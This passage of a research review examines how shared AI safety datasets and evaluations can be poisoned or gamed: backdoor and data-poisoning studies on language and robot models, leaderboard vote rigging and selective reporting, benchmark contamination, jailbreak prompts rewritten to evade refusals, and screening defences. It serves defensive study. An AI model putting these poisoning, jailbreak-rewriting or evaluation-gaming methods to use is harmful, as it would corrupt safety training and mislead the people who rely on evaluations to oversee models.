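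However, 0.1% of this training set is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the weaker trigger, in a single run, and the final success rate was 1.4%, compared with 20.0% in the matching run with the full 0.1%. They therefore showed that a large amount of poison can survive realistic later training, but they found only a faint effect from a small amount. They trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training set.

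In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that later training on clean data can suppress a backdoor. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so that a trigger phrase would make the models comply with harmful requests. When they poisoned 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%), the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then cut this rate to almost zero in every model, with either of two common methods.

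Poisoning both stages defeated the protection. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples, about 22 items, and up to 1% of the preference pairs raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With the other method of preference training, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both worked. A developer who tested the two datasets separately could have judged each harmless. One contributor could poison both stages if the developer used the same pool for each.

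Both teams took preference examples from the same public dataset on harmless behaviour, so their results probably differ because the backdoors differ. Training a model to refuse harmful requests directly opposes a backdoor that makes it comply, but has little bearing on which command an agent should run. If this explanation is right, safety training may remove the faults it happens to target and leave others in place.

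### Model size

About a year before the fixed-count result, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested whether larger models are easier to poison (*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, 2024). They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples taught one of three faults: answering harmful requests, showing political bias, or writing insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

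Larger models learned the first two faults more readily. The third fault, the only backdoor, showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant after the full five passes through the data. The Gemma 2 models were an exception, as the larger versions appeared less vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually resistant. They did not test poisoned shares below 0.5% or vary the size of the dataset.

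Souly and colleagues later increased training data along with model size, as developers do in practice. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same, even though these documents made up a smaller share of a larger model's training data. This fits Bowen and colleagues' finding if larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the smaller share. Hu and colleagues held the data fixed, as Bowen and colleagues had, and the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%.

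*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend after clean fine-tuning. The experiments used models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and poison that favoured one company over a rival. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the models' preference before fine-tuning shifted by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean fine-tuning, a shift of 7.4 points remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest. Both results may be right, because these models were mostly smaller than Hu and colleagues' and the poison produced a mild bias with no trigger.

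On balance, larger models seem to learn poisoned behavior at least as easily as smaller ones, but it is unclear whether they retain it better. The largest model these teams poisoned from the start of pretraining had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

### Poison that passes a quality filter

Developers often score examples for quality and train only on the best. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, tested whether this removes poison. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones, used an automatic quality score to discard up to 90% of the total, and fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on what remained. The poisoned examples used no trigger and were meant to weaken the models' safeguards generally.

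The filter worked well on openly harmful examples. Discarding the lowest-scoring 10% of the data left 30 of the 100, and discarding 90% left none. But more than 90 of the poisoned examples that Li and colleagues had designed to get past filtering survived even the 90% cut. Only about 200 examples remained after that cut, so filtering had raised the poisoned share from 5% to about 45%.

An automated judge then rated the models' answers to 330 harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5. The models averaged 1.1 to 1.7 before fine-tuning and about 1.7 after Li and colleagues trained them on strictly filtered clean data. With the surviving poison, they scored 3.3 to 4.0. One model scored worse with the strictest filter than with no filter (3.30 compared with 2.55). The same poison also survived two other quality filters and harmed models with up to 70 billion parameters, so an attacker might not need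 to know which filter or model a developer uses.

More clean data reduced the damage here, although the benefit levelled off. This differs from the backdoor experiments, perhaps because the fault affected ordinary requests, where clean examples also influence the model. Li and colleagues used at most about 3,000 examples, so they did not show what 100 poisoned items would do in a much larger dataset. Quality scores are not meant to measure safety, and screening designed to catch poison might do better.

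### A community robotics dataset

Robotics researchers already train on data that strangers contribute. LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform, had a community collection of 481 datasets with about 22,900 episodes, each a recording of a robot doing a task. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) tested how few bad episodes could disable a robot trained on such data.

Researchers recorded a robot arm placing a Lego brick on a black square, and fine-tuned smolVLA, a small model, on 320 clean episodes with zero, one or three poisoned episodes added. They ran 120 trials with each version. Without the trigger word, all three versions succeeded about half the time. With the trigger word, the success rate fell to 6.7% for the model trained on one poisoned episode and to zero for the model trained on three, which moved the arm to a fixed position instead.

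The trigger word also impaired the unpoisoned model, which succeeded in only 27.8% of trials when the word appeared, so poisoning did not cause part of the fall from 50%. The fixed position after three poisoned episodes is better evidence of a backdoor, because it matched the behaviour the poison was meant to teach.

Bühler and Schutera estimate that an attacker would need to contribute about 230 poisoned episodes to affect the whole community collection. They calculated this by applying the roughly 1% share from their experiment to the collection's 22,900 episodes, but did not test it. If the attack requires a fixed number of episodes rather than a fixed share, three might be enough. However, the collection covers many tasks and robots, and an attack that works on one repeated task might need far more examples to affect them all. The experiment covered only one robot, one model, one task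 and one trigger word, so its results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### From the laboratory to a pool

These teams put poisoned data into the training set themselves or simulated its arrival, and most used general text or public fine-tuning data. None submitted poisoned data to a working safety pool. How well the results apply to such a pool depends on whether a real contributor has the access that the experimenters gave their attacker.

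| Study | Access given to the attacker | Contributor with similar access |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Write a few hundred documents or fine-tuning examples | Web author; pool member supplying labelled examples |
| Bowen and colleagues | Add 25 to 100 fine-tuning examples, including answers | Pool member supplying full examples |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Control all the data and the training process | None; only the model's publisher |
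| Hu and colleagues | Add about 500,000 documents to general text | Someone who can publish on a very large scale |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Replace examples at two stages of training | Member whose data a developer uses at both stages |
| Li and colleagues | Add 100 full examples, after preparing them with a quality scorer and a model | Technically skilled pool member |
| Bühler and Schutera | Add complete recordings to a shared dataset | Anyone, if the dataset is open |

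A member organisation comes closest to the access these experiments assume. It can submit data in bulk, so 250 or even 1,000 items might not stand out. But it has more to lose than a stranger, because it is easier to identify and expel. Most of the fine-tuning experiments let the attacker write the model's answer as well as the prompt. An operator can remove that part of the access by accepting only prompts and writing the answers or labels independently.

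A bounty hunter usually submits only attacks, and the developer decides how to label them. This is only a partial defence. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that contributors who could submit only jailbreaks could still cause both false positives and false negatives in a classifier retrained on collected jailbreaks, with about 1% of its training data. Supplying enough items may be harder. Participants in the Gray Swan contest averaged about 19 successful attacks each, so it would take about 13 of them to produce 250. One very productive attacker, or one with several accounts, could still reach that number.

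An anonymous user is unlikely to get any single document into a general training set. Graf and colleagues estimated a 0.13% chance that a comment aimed at a random web page would end up in one. Only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, about 72% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Placing 250 documents would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Graf and colleagues simulated the process rather than posting on real sites, where defences against bots could lower the odds further.

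Anonymous users can get data into a safety pool with a public submission form much more easily than into a web-crawled dataset, because they can submit it directly instead of hoping that a crawler picks up a comment. The main obstacle is whatever vetting the pool's operator does before anyone trains on the data.

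## How shared evaluation sets are gamed and protected

A shared test can fail even when every item is genuine and correctly labelled, because a developer's own training data may contain the test items. An operator can look for poisoned training data among the submissions to the pool, but this contamination happens outside the pool and leaves the test items unchanged. Suppose a model responds safely to 80% of 1,000 test prompts. If its developer obtains 300 of them and trains the model to refuse those, the score rises to about 86%, although the model may be no safer on anything else.

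A developer who can add questions can also gain by choosing ones that favor its own model. Suppose ten developers contribute 100 prompts each, and their models are equally safe, each scoring 80%. One developer then swaps in prompts that its own model always handles safely and its rivals' models handle safely only 60% of the time. Its score rises to 82% and theirs fall to 78%, though each prompt may be a fair question. This kind of gaming needs a sizeable share of the questions because each question counts only once, so capping each contributor's share helps prevent it. A cap works less well against poisoning, because a backdoor may need only 250 items in a pool of any size.

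### Selective submission to a public leaderboard

Much of the evidence on gaming comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena. It measures which answers people prefer, not which are safe, but it has the same weak points as a safety test that outsiders help to write. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength ξ and assumes that

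P(A beats B) = e^ξ_A / (e^ξ_A + e^ξ_B)

The site then converts the strengths to a published scale, on which a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and that developers could withhold the scores of variants they didn't release. Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so it contains some random error. The highest of several scores therefore tends to be too high, even if the models are identical.

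Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They submitted one Cohere model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap. This is correct, since each margin was about 20 points either way and a 17-point gap is well within chance. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that chance. If 27 identical models each had a similar margin, the highest score would be roughly 20 points too high on average.

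LMArena argues more convincingly that new votes keep arriving after release and gradually remove the error. It estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. The simulated gain deserves little weight anyway, because their paper gives it as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

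The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated privilege of a few companies. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as the site can handle. It also says that helping developers find their best model is good. That argument is reasonable if the best variant really is better and the public gets it, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard matched the one on sale.

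Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the prompts visitors typed. To test how much this data helps, they fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data, keeping the amount of training fixed. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result does not apply to live voting, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge. Many safety tests also use fixed prompts and an automated judge, so the result is a useful warning for them.

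### Rigged votes and chosen questions

Outsiders can also change the rankings. In a simulation in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), an attacker learned to recognise one model's answers and always voted for it. A model in 129th place needed 126 of these votes to rise one place and 1,246 to rise 50. When the attacker recognised the model only 90% of the time, rising 50 places took 1,383 votes. The attacker would spend most of the effort waiting for that model to appear, because any one model is in only about 1% of contests. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that rising a single place would take more than 10,000 contests.

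Min and colleagues also found a much more efficient method. The Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote against a rival can help a model that isn't being compared. They replayed about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and added rigged votes on every pair that came up. Hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In one example, a small Microsoft model gained 15 places, compared with one place when about 27,000 ordinary votes came in.

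*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains this through election theory. A Bradley-Terry ranking behaves like a Borda count, which ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to the others on the ballot. Changing the other candidates can therefore change the winner, even if nobody's opinion of the leading two has changed.

The team tested three attacks on about 100,000 past votes covering 55 models. In the first, the attacker voted for the favoured model if it appeared and otherwise for the weaker of the two. With up to 10,000 rigged votes, this could put any of 15 models into the top five. Gains of two or three places generally took fewer than 2,000 votes. The second attack added ten copies of a model that loses to the favoured one but beats its rivals. Most gains were between one and seven places, but one model jumped from 19th to 4th. In the third, the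 attacker asked questions only in the language where the favoured model did best compared with the others. Together, the three attacks could raise a model by as many as 45 places.

These teams all worked on stored votes, so they measured what the scoring formula allows, not what would get past the site's bot detection and daily voting limits. Ten thousand votes is also a tenth of the data Fleisig and colleagues used. But the choice of language would be hard to police, because the attacker can vote honestly every time. This is the same tactic as contributing 100 convenient prompts, as the developer did, but shown with real data. As Fleisig and colleagues note, the bias can also outlast the leaderboard if someone later turns the collected prompts into a fixed test.

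### Safety prompts with giveaway wording

AdvBench and HarmBench are public collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined whether these requests resemble real attacks and found that many contain openly incriminating phrases, such as "without getting caught", that someone trying to get past a safeguard would be unlikely to use.

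Many AdvBench prompts are also near-copies of one another. At a strict similarity threshold, more than 45% of its 520 prompts had a near-duplicate in the set. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. A model that learns to refuse one request can therefore score points for refusing many versions of it. In HarmBench, only 16% of prompts were duplicated at the looser threshold.

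Golchin and Wetter removed the near-duplicates and had a language model rewrite the remaining prompts without the giveaway wording, keeping the harmful purpose and the details. They tested ten models on both versions, then repeated the test on a third collection, StrongREJECT, which they had not used to develop the rewriting method.

| Test set | Prompts used | Attack success, original wording | Attack success, rewritten |
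|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

The increase is too large to dismiss, but wording may not explain all of it, because the rewriting also moved some requests into fictional settings, which could weaken a refusal by itself. The same language model, GPT-5.1, rewrote the prompts and judged the answers, although the team compared its judgments with people's.

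Some of the original prompts may also be poor tests of harm. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) points out that deleting one hostile word from some common test prompts leaves a request that any developer would allow. A model that answers the reworded version has given a malicious user useful information, but it has not necessarily made a mistake. Golchin and Wetter reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by counting an answer as a success only if it was unsafe and practical with respect to the original purpose.

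Hollinsworth and colleagues built a set of 179 prompts about weapons and malicious code that they considered harmful however they were worded. In their internal tests, many jailbreaks that looked very effective on older sets were much less useful on this one, though they gave no figures. Trying the rewriting method on these prompts would help distinguish unsafe models from ambiguous questions.

Golchin and Wetter suspect that developers' safety training and internal tests contain the same giveaway phrases, because a method designed around public prompts worked on all ten models. They did not inspect any developer's training data. If they are right, training on similar questions can inflate a model's score on a safety test even if it has seen none of the test's questions. Some test sets also share prompts. StrongREJECT includes 25 prompts taken directly from the older AdvBench, out of 313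 in total, so a developer who trains on AdvBench could contaminate StrongREJECT without knowing it.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

Access to test questions is more contentious when one of the companies being tested owns them. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time that day.

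The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch, apologised in a reply and confirmed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. He also said there was "a verbal agreement" not to train on them, as Fortune (2025) also reported.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch could test any model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. For 50 of these problems, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

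Epoch's accounts do not fully match. Besiroglu wrote that the contract prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding, but Epoch later said it could have told contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. Both could be true if only the company's name was secret. Besiroglu also described the held-out problems as though they existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said the team was still developing them. The mathematician believed OpenAI's 25% score was genuine, but said Epoch could not yet vouch for it.

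An OpenAI employee said, in a statement that bruce reposted on a forum, that OpenAI did not use FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. The employee said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had finalized the training data and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version.

Critics replied that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring many small experimental models and keeping the changes that raise their scores. Rivals without the questions would have to ask Epoch to test each model, which is too slow to guide daily research. The employee denied that OpenAI did this for o1 and o3, but the company could do it for later models without breaking a promise not to train on the problems.

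Holding out some problems or solutions lets outsiders check whether a model scores higher on the material its developer has seen. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 of the main problems at the time, and the solutions to 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the others. On the hardest tier, it instead did worse on the problems OpenAI could see, solving 25% of them and 55% of the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but with only 53 held-out solutions in the main set, a standard test could reliably distinguish a gap from chance only if it were about 15 points or more.

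The episode also harmed Epoch's relationship with the question writers, some of whom might have refused to contribute if they had known about the industry funding and data access. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about such arrangements before they take part.

### Hidden questions and marker strings

MLCommons protects its AILuminate benchmark by keeping the scored prompts secret. *AILuminate* (2025) describes two sets of 12,000 English prompts that paid suppliers wrote to the same design. Developers can request the practice set, a tenth of which is public, but not the official set used for grading.

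Keeping the official prompts secret stops a developer from training on them. A matching practice set also helps expose overfitting, because a model that has merely learned the practice prompts should do worse on the official ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set and a score near 90%, even a gap of one percentage point would be hard to explain by chance, provided the prompts are not near-copies of one another.

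When questions are hidden, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update, about 19 months after the launch, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Problems this difficult would contain errors even if they were public, but more people would have been looking for them. Hiding questions also means that people have to trust whoever runs the test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluator" for any organisation that hides part of its evaluation, whether it collects public votes or writes its own questions. A company that both ranks models and sells services to their developers would have a conflict of interest.

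A supplier who wrote some of the prompts can still leak them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may not need a leak, because the tester has to send the hidden prompts there. Some companies offer a service that keeps no logs, but the tester has to trust them to keep that promise. Even if the prompts stay secret, a developer can train on others in the same style, a weakness that the rewritten AdvBench prompts seem to expose.

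A marker string, or canary, is a long random sequence that the operator puts in every file containing test questions. It helps honest developers find the files and delete them from their training data, though it does not prevent copying. It can also provide evidence that a model was trained on the files. Suppose the operator generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one with the questions and keeps the others secret. The operator later measures the probability a model assigns to each string. If the model was not trained on the files, the published string has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

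Marker strings take almost no effort to add, but testing whether a model has seen one requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. The strings mainly catch carelessness, since a dishonest developer can delete them before training. They can also miss accidental exposure, because an innocent developer may pick up the questions from a website that reposted them without the string.

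### Rotation and submission limits

Replacing the questions limits how long a leak remains useful. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, uses new problems for every round. For its third round, First Proof (2026) tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, and thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions on 8 and 9 October. On 14 October it published the problems, solutions and reviews, which allows anyone to check the grading.

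Rotation is expensive because each round needs new questions and, here, new expert grading. It also makes progress harder to measure. OpenAI's system solved seven of the ten problems, two more than in the previous round, but the new problems may have been easier. AILuminate uses a cheaper form of rotation, in which MLCommons moves reserve prompts into the official set and watches for signs of overfitting. A contributor who writes the new questions can defeat either scheme by passing them to a developer before the test.

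Evaluation sets can use unsolved problems, which have no answers to leak. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026 and had a computer check each proposed proof. The best of five systems, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom still do not regard contamination as solved, because parts of a solution may already be in the literature. Epoch saw something similar when GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to shortcut a FrontierMath problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about.

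Limits on submissions reduce the best-of-many problem but do not remove it. Singh and colleagues propose letting each developer test perhaps three variants at a time and publishing every score permanently. With the margins of error in Cohere's experiment, the best of three identical models would score about 9 points too high on average, compared with roughly 20 for the best of 27. A developer could also test 27 variants in nine rounds of three, or enter more through a subsidiary. Publishing every score is harder to evade because readers can see how many attempts there were, but companies may be reluctant to reveal unreleased models.

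LMArena chose a milder rule. If a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel before a release, the site will label the score provisional until it has collected another 2,000 votes. A score based only on votes cast after the developer has chosen which variant to release would have no selection bias. The rule delays the final score, and the ranking is less certain in the meantime.

### Outside testers and confidential evaluation

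An outside tester can stop a developer from choosing favourable settings or reporting only its best run. Epoch AI tested top models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found no significant difference between its scores and the developers' for any of them. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. This is evidence against misreporting but not against contamination, because a model that had memorised the questions would score equally well for both testers.

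Outside testing takes money and expert time, and the tester needs access to the model, sometimes before release. In First Proof's third round, running one system on ten problems cost $36 and running another cost $1,888, not counting the work of the thirty reviewers. The developer can still cheat by giving the tester a more cautious version than the one it sells. A sponsor that has seen the questions also keeps its advantage, even if someone else runs the test.

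Confidential evaluation hides the questions from the developer and the model's files from the tester. It can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that uses encryption to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. Both sides first inspect the program that will run the test. The developer then supplies an encrypted model, and the tester supplies encrypted questions. Once the enclave proves that it is running the agreed program, both sides release their keys, and the enclave outputs only the score.

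Running an encrypted evaluation on secure hardware keeps the questions off the developer's servers, which ordinary hidden tests do not. It also helps protect the developer's model from being copied by a rival or a government. However, large models run on many chips at once, and protecting all of them adds cost and complexity. If the grader makes a strange decision, nobody can read the answer to find out why. Both sides also have to trust the hardware. A developer can still submit a safer model than the one it sells, unless somebody compares a digital fingerprint of the tested files with one of the files in use. Encryption also can't prevent a question writer from leaking the prompts beforehand.

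Developers and governments share some test material privately. The Frontier Model Forum has evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, and the British and American government institutes received all the attacks from the Gray Swan contest. Keeping a set private prevents web crawlers from collecting it for training data, but when developers pool their tests, the companies being tested can read the questions. If one member trains on the questions, the others see only that its score has improved. Government institutes do not sell competing models, so they have less reason to cheat. But an institute that tests a model through the company's own service must send its questions to the developer, as any other outside tester must.

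## Checking contributions before and after they enter a pool

Suppose a small security firm sends 40 prompts to a pool and says they get a chatbot to explain how to make weapons. It labels all of them harmful and offers them as training data for safety classifiers. The pool's operator can check who sent the prompts, whether anyone has altered them, whether they work and whether the labels are right. It can also hold the prompts back for a while, measure their effect on a trained classifier, and withdraw them if the firm turns out to be dishonest, but poisoned prompts can pass most of these checks.

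The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI wrote with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommended it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance is mostly about organisations protecting the data they use, but much of it also applies to a shared pool.

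### Identity, signatures and fingerprints

The operator first confirms that the firm exists and that the sender works there. This makes a Sybil attack harder and gives the operator someone to question or expel. These checks don't show that the prompts were sent in good faith, or even that the employee sent them. Unit 42 (2026), the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker used a Red Hat employee's compromised account to get malicious code past review. The code ended up in at least 32 software packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week. The packages carried valid provenance certificates because Red Hat's real build process had produced them.

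A file fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one letter in one prompt produces a completely different string. If the firm's hash matches the one the operator computes, the file has arrived unaltered, provided nobody has also tampered with the firm's hash. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file. The agencies recommend signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the new version.

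These checks only detect changes made after the firm signed the file. If the firm poisoned its prompts before signing, the file will still pass.

A single hash for a whole file also can't show which part has changed. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) describes a system that hashes each column of a table separately and combines the results, so a changed label can be traced to the label column. It also warns that the administrator of a central list of hashes can quietly rewrite the list. The agencies recommend a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit. Each new entry can include the previous entry's hash, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone other than the operator should keep a copy of the latest hash, because the operator could otherwise rebuild the whole chain.

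### Pools that hold links

Fingerprints are especially important when a pool contains web addresses and its users download the contents later, because the page a user downloads may differ from the one the operator checked. An incident database may link to news articles, for example, and a jailbreak collection may link to forum posts.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this gap. They studied ten image datasets that consisted of links with captions or names. Some of the linked domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and put new images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled roughly 40,000 images, or 0.01% of a dataset of about 400 million.

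The team bought several expired domains for each dataset and recorded requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a private test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of one dataset, and succeeded 60% of the time in making a model misclassify a chosen image. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out a real attack.

The team proposed publishing a hash with each link and discarding any download that didn't match. Six of the datasets added hashes after the team warned their maintainers, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. The agencies endorsed the remedy in 2025 and advised curators to download the data again periodically and remove or flag anything that had changed.

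Researchers still share datasets as links. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding a large image collection whose publishers distribute only links because of copyright and bandwidth. When a link was dead, the download program replaced it with another from the list. Two teams that download such a collection at different times may therefore train on different images, even without an attacker.

Strict hash checks can discard a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of one dataset with what was online in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still available, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash, so many of the other 1.8 million may have been harmless. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual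 hash.

Text is easier to handle because a program can convert it to a standard form before hashing it. *Same Data, Different Bytes* (2026) tests integrity checks on 36 sets of structured data, each with altered contents and with the same contents encoded differently. The operator must be careful about what to standardise in jailbreaks, because an attack may depend on unusual spacing or characters. A fingerprint that ignores them could treat the attack and a harmless prompt as the same item.

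A pool of short prompts can avoid most of these problems by storing the text itself. Where copyright prevents this, the pool can follow the example of *HackerSignal* (2026), a collection of cybersecurity posts from many sources. For posts that it can't republish, *HackerSignal* gives the source, time, text length and hash. Anyone who obtains the text elsewhere can then check that it matches.

### Provenance records

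A provenance record for the firm's 40 prompts might show that its staff wrote 25, copied 10 from a public forum and generated 5 with a language model. If the forum later proves unreliable, the operator can find the 10 prompts that came from it. The record can also show that two contributors copied the same post, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Organisations record these details in different ways, which makes the records hard to compare automatically. OASIS (2025), a standards body, announced a committee to develop a common format, with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft for public review until 12 June 2026. The draft covers where data came from, how it moved, and its integrity and quality.

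A standard format lets software detect missing information, but a contributor can still enter false data. The agencies make a similar point about content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. These records help people judge whether a file is authentic, but they can't establish whether its content is true.

### Reproducing a jailbreak and checking its label

The operator next tries the firm's prompts on the chatbot. If one works, the flaw is real, at least in the version tested. If none works, the firm may still have found a real flaw. An attack that works 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, and about a 1% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The developer may also have fixed the flaw since the firm found it.

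Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the success rates published for some jailbreaks, partly because researchers define success differently. Some count any response that isn't an explicit refusal, while others count only responses that fulfil the harmful request. Attacks tuned to one model may also fail on another. To account for these differences, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reimplemented 30 published attacks, eight of them from the paper's text alone, and tested each with the original paper's target model, settings and definition of success. A pool can make reproduction easier by asking for these details on its submission form.

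Mistakes in judging the model's responses can also make a useless prompt look effective. When Maple and colleagues tested their automated judge against human labels, it rated 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as harmful. With that second error rate, a prompt that never drew a harmful response would appear to succeed about 38% of the time.

The judge's error rates evidently vary between sets of responses. In the main benchmark it marked only 18.65% of responses under attack as unsafe, which would be impossible if both error rates had stayed the same. An operator therefore needs to test a judge on responses like those in its own pool. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends doing this with independently assigned labels, and repeating the judgments to see whether they change. Comparing overall success rates is not enough, because false positives and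 false negatives can cancel out.

Independent relabelling means that someone labels each item without seeing the contributor's label. This would expose the firm if it had labelled ordinary medical questions as jailbreaks. The method works best for simple questions. In a trial by Maple and colleagues, nine people reviewed 40 responses, and their agreement score was 0.88 for whether a response was unsafe, 0.63 for how much it would help someone cause harm, and 0.54 for whether it treated the harm as acceptable. One person then labelled the rest of the 859 responses, and nobody checked those labels.

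A poisoned prompt can also be a working jailbreak with the correct label. Huang and colleagues hid instructions in jailbreaks to corrupt the training examples that a developer's system would generate from them. The instructions told the model to carry out the original jailbreak in any other setting. A language model that checked whether submissions were harmful accepted 97% of the poisoned ones and 90% of the clean ones, so this check would have slightly raised the proportion of poisoned submissions in the pool.

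### A measured screening test

Huang and colleagues also tested a screen for this kind of poison. A language model checked each submission for instructions aimed at the system that generates training examples. They tested it on 300 clean jailbreaks and 18 of each of seven types of poisoned jailbreak. The screen wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean submissions and missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones. It missed 24.1% of the type it handled worst.

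The table applies the average rates to 10,000 submissions, of which 100 are poisoned.

| | Submitted | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,900 | 376 | 9,524 |
| Poisoned | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 466 | 9,534 |

Screening cuts the poisoned share of the pool from 1% to about 0.1%. However, roughly four in five rejected submissions are clean, because clean submissions outnumber poisoned ones 99 to 1 before screening. If only 10 of the 10,000 submissions were poisoned, about 98% of the rejections would be mistakes.

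These figures are approximate. The test included only 126 poisoned jailbreaks, so the average miss rate could have ranged from about 6% to 17% by chance alone, and a real pool may contain a different mix of poison. The poisoned items also followed fixed, handwritten templates. Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker who adapts to the screen could get substantially more through. If an operator explains each rejection to help honest contributors, those explanations would also help attackers adapt.

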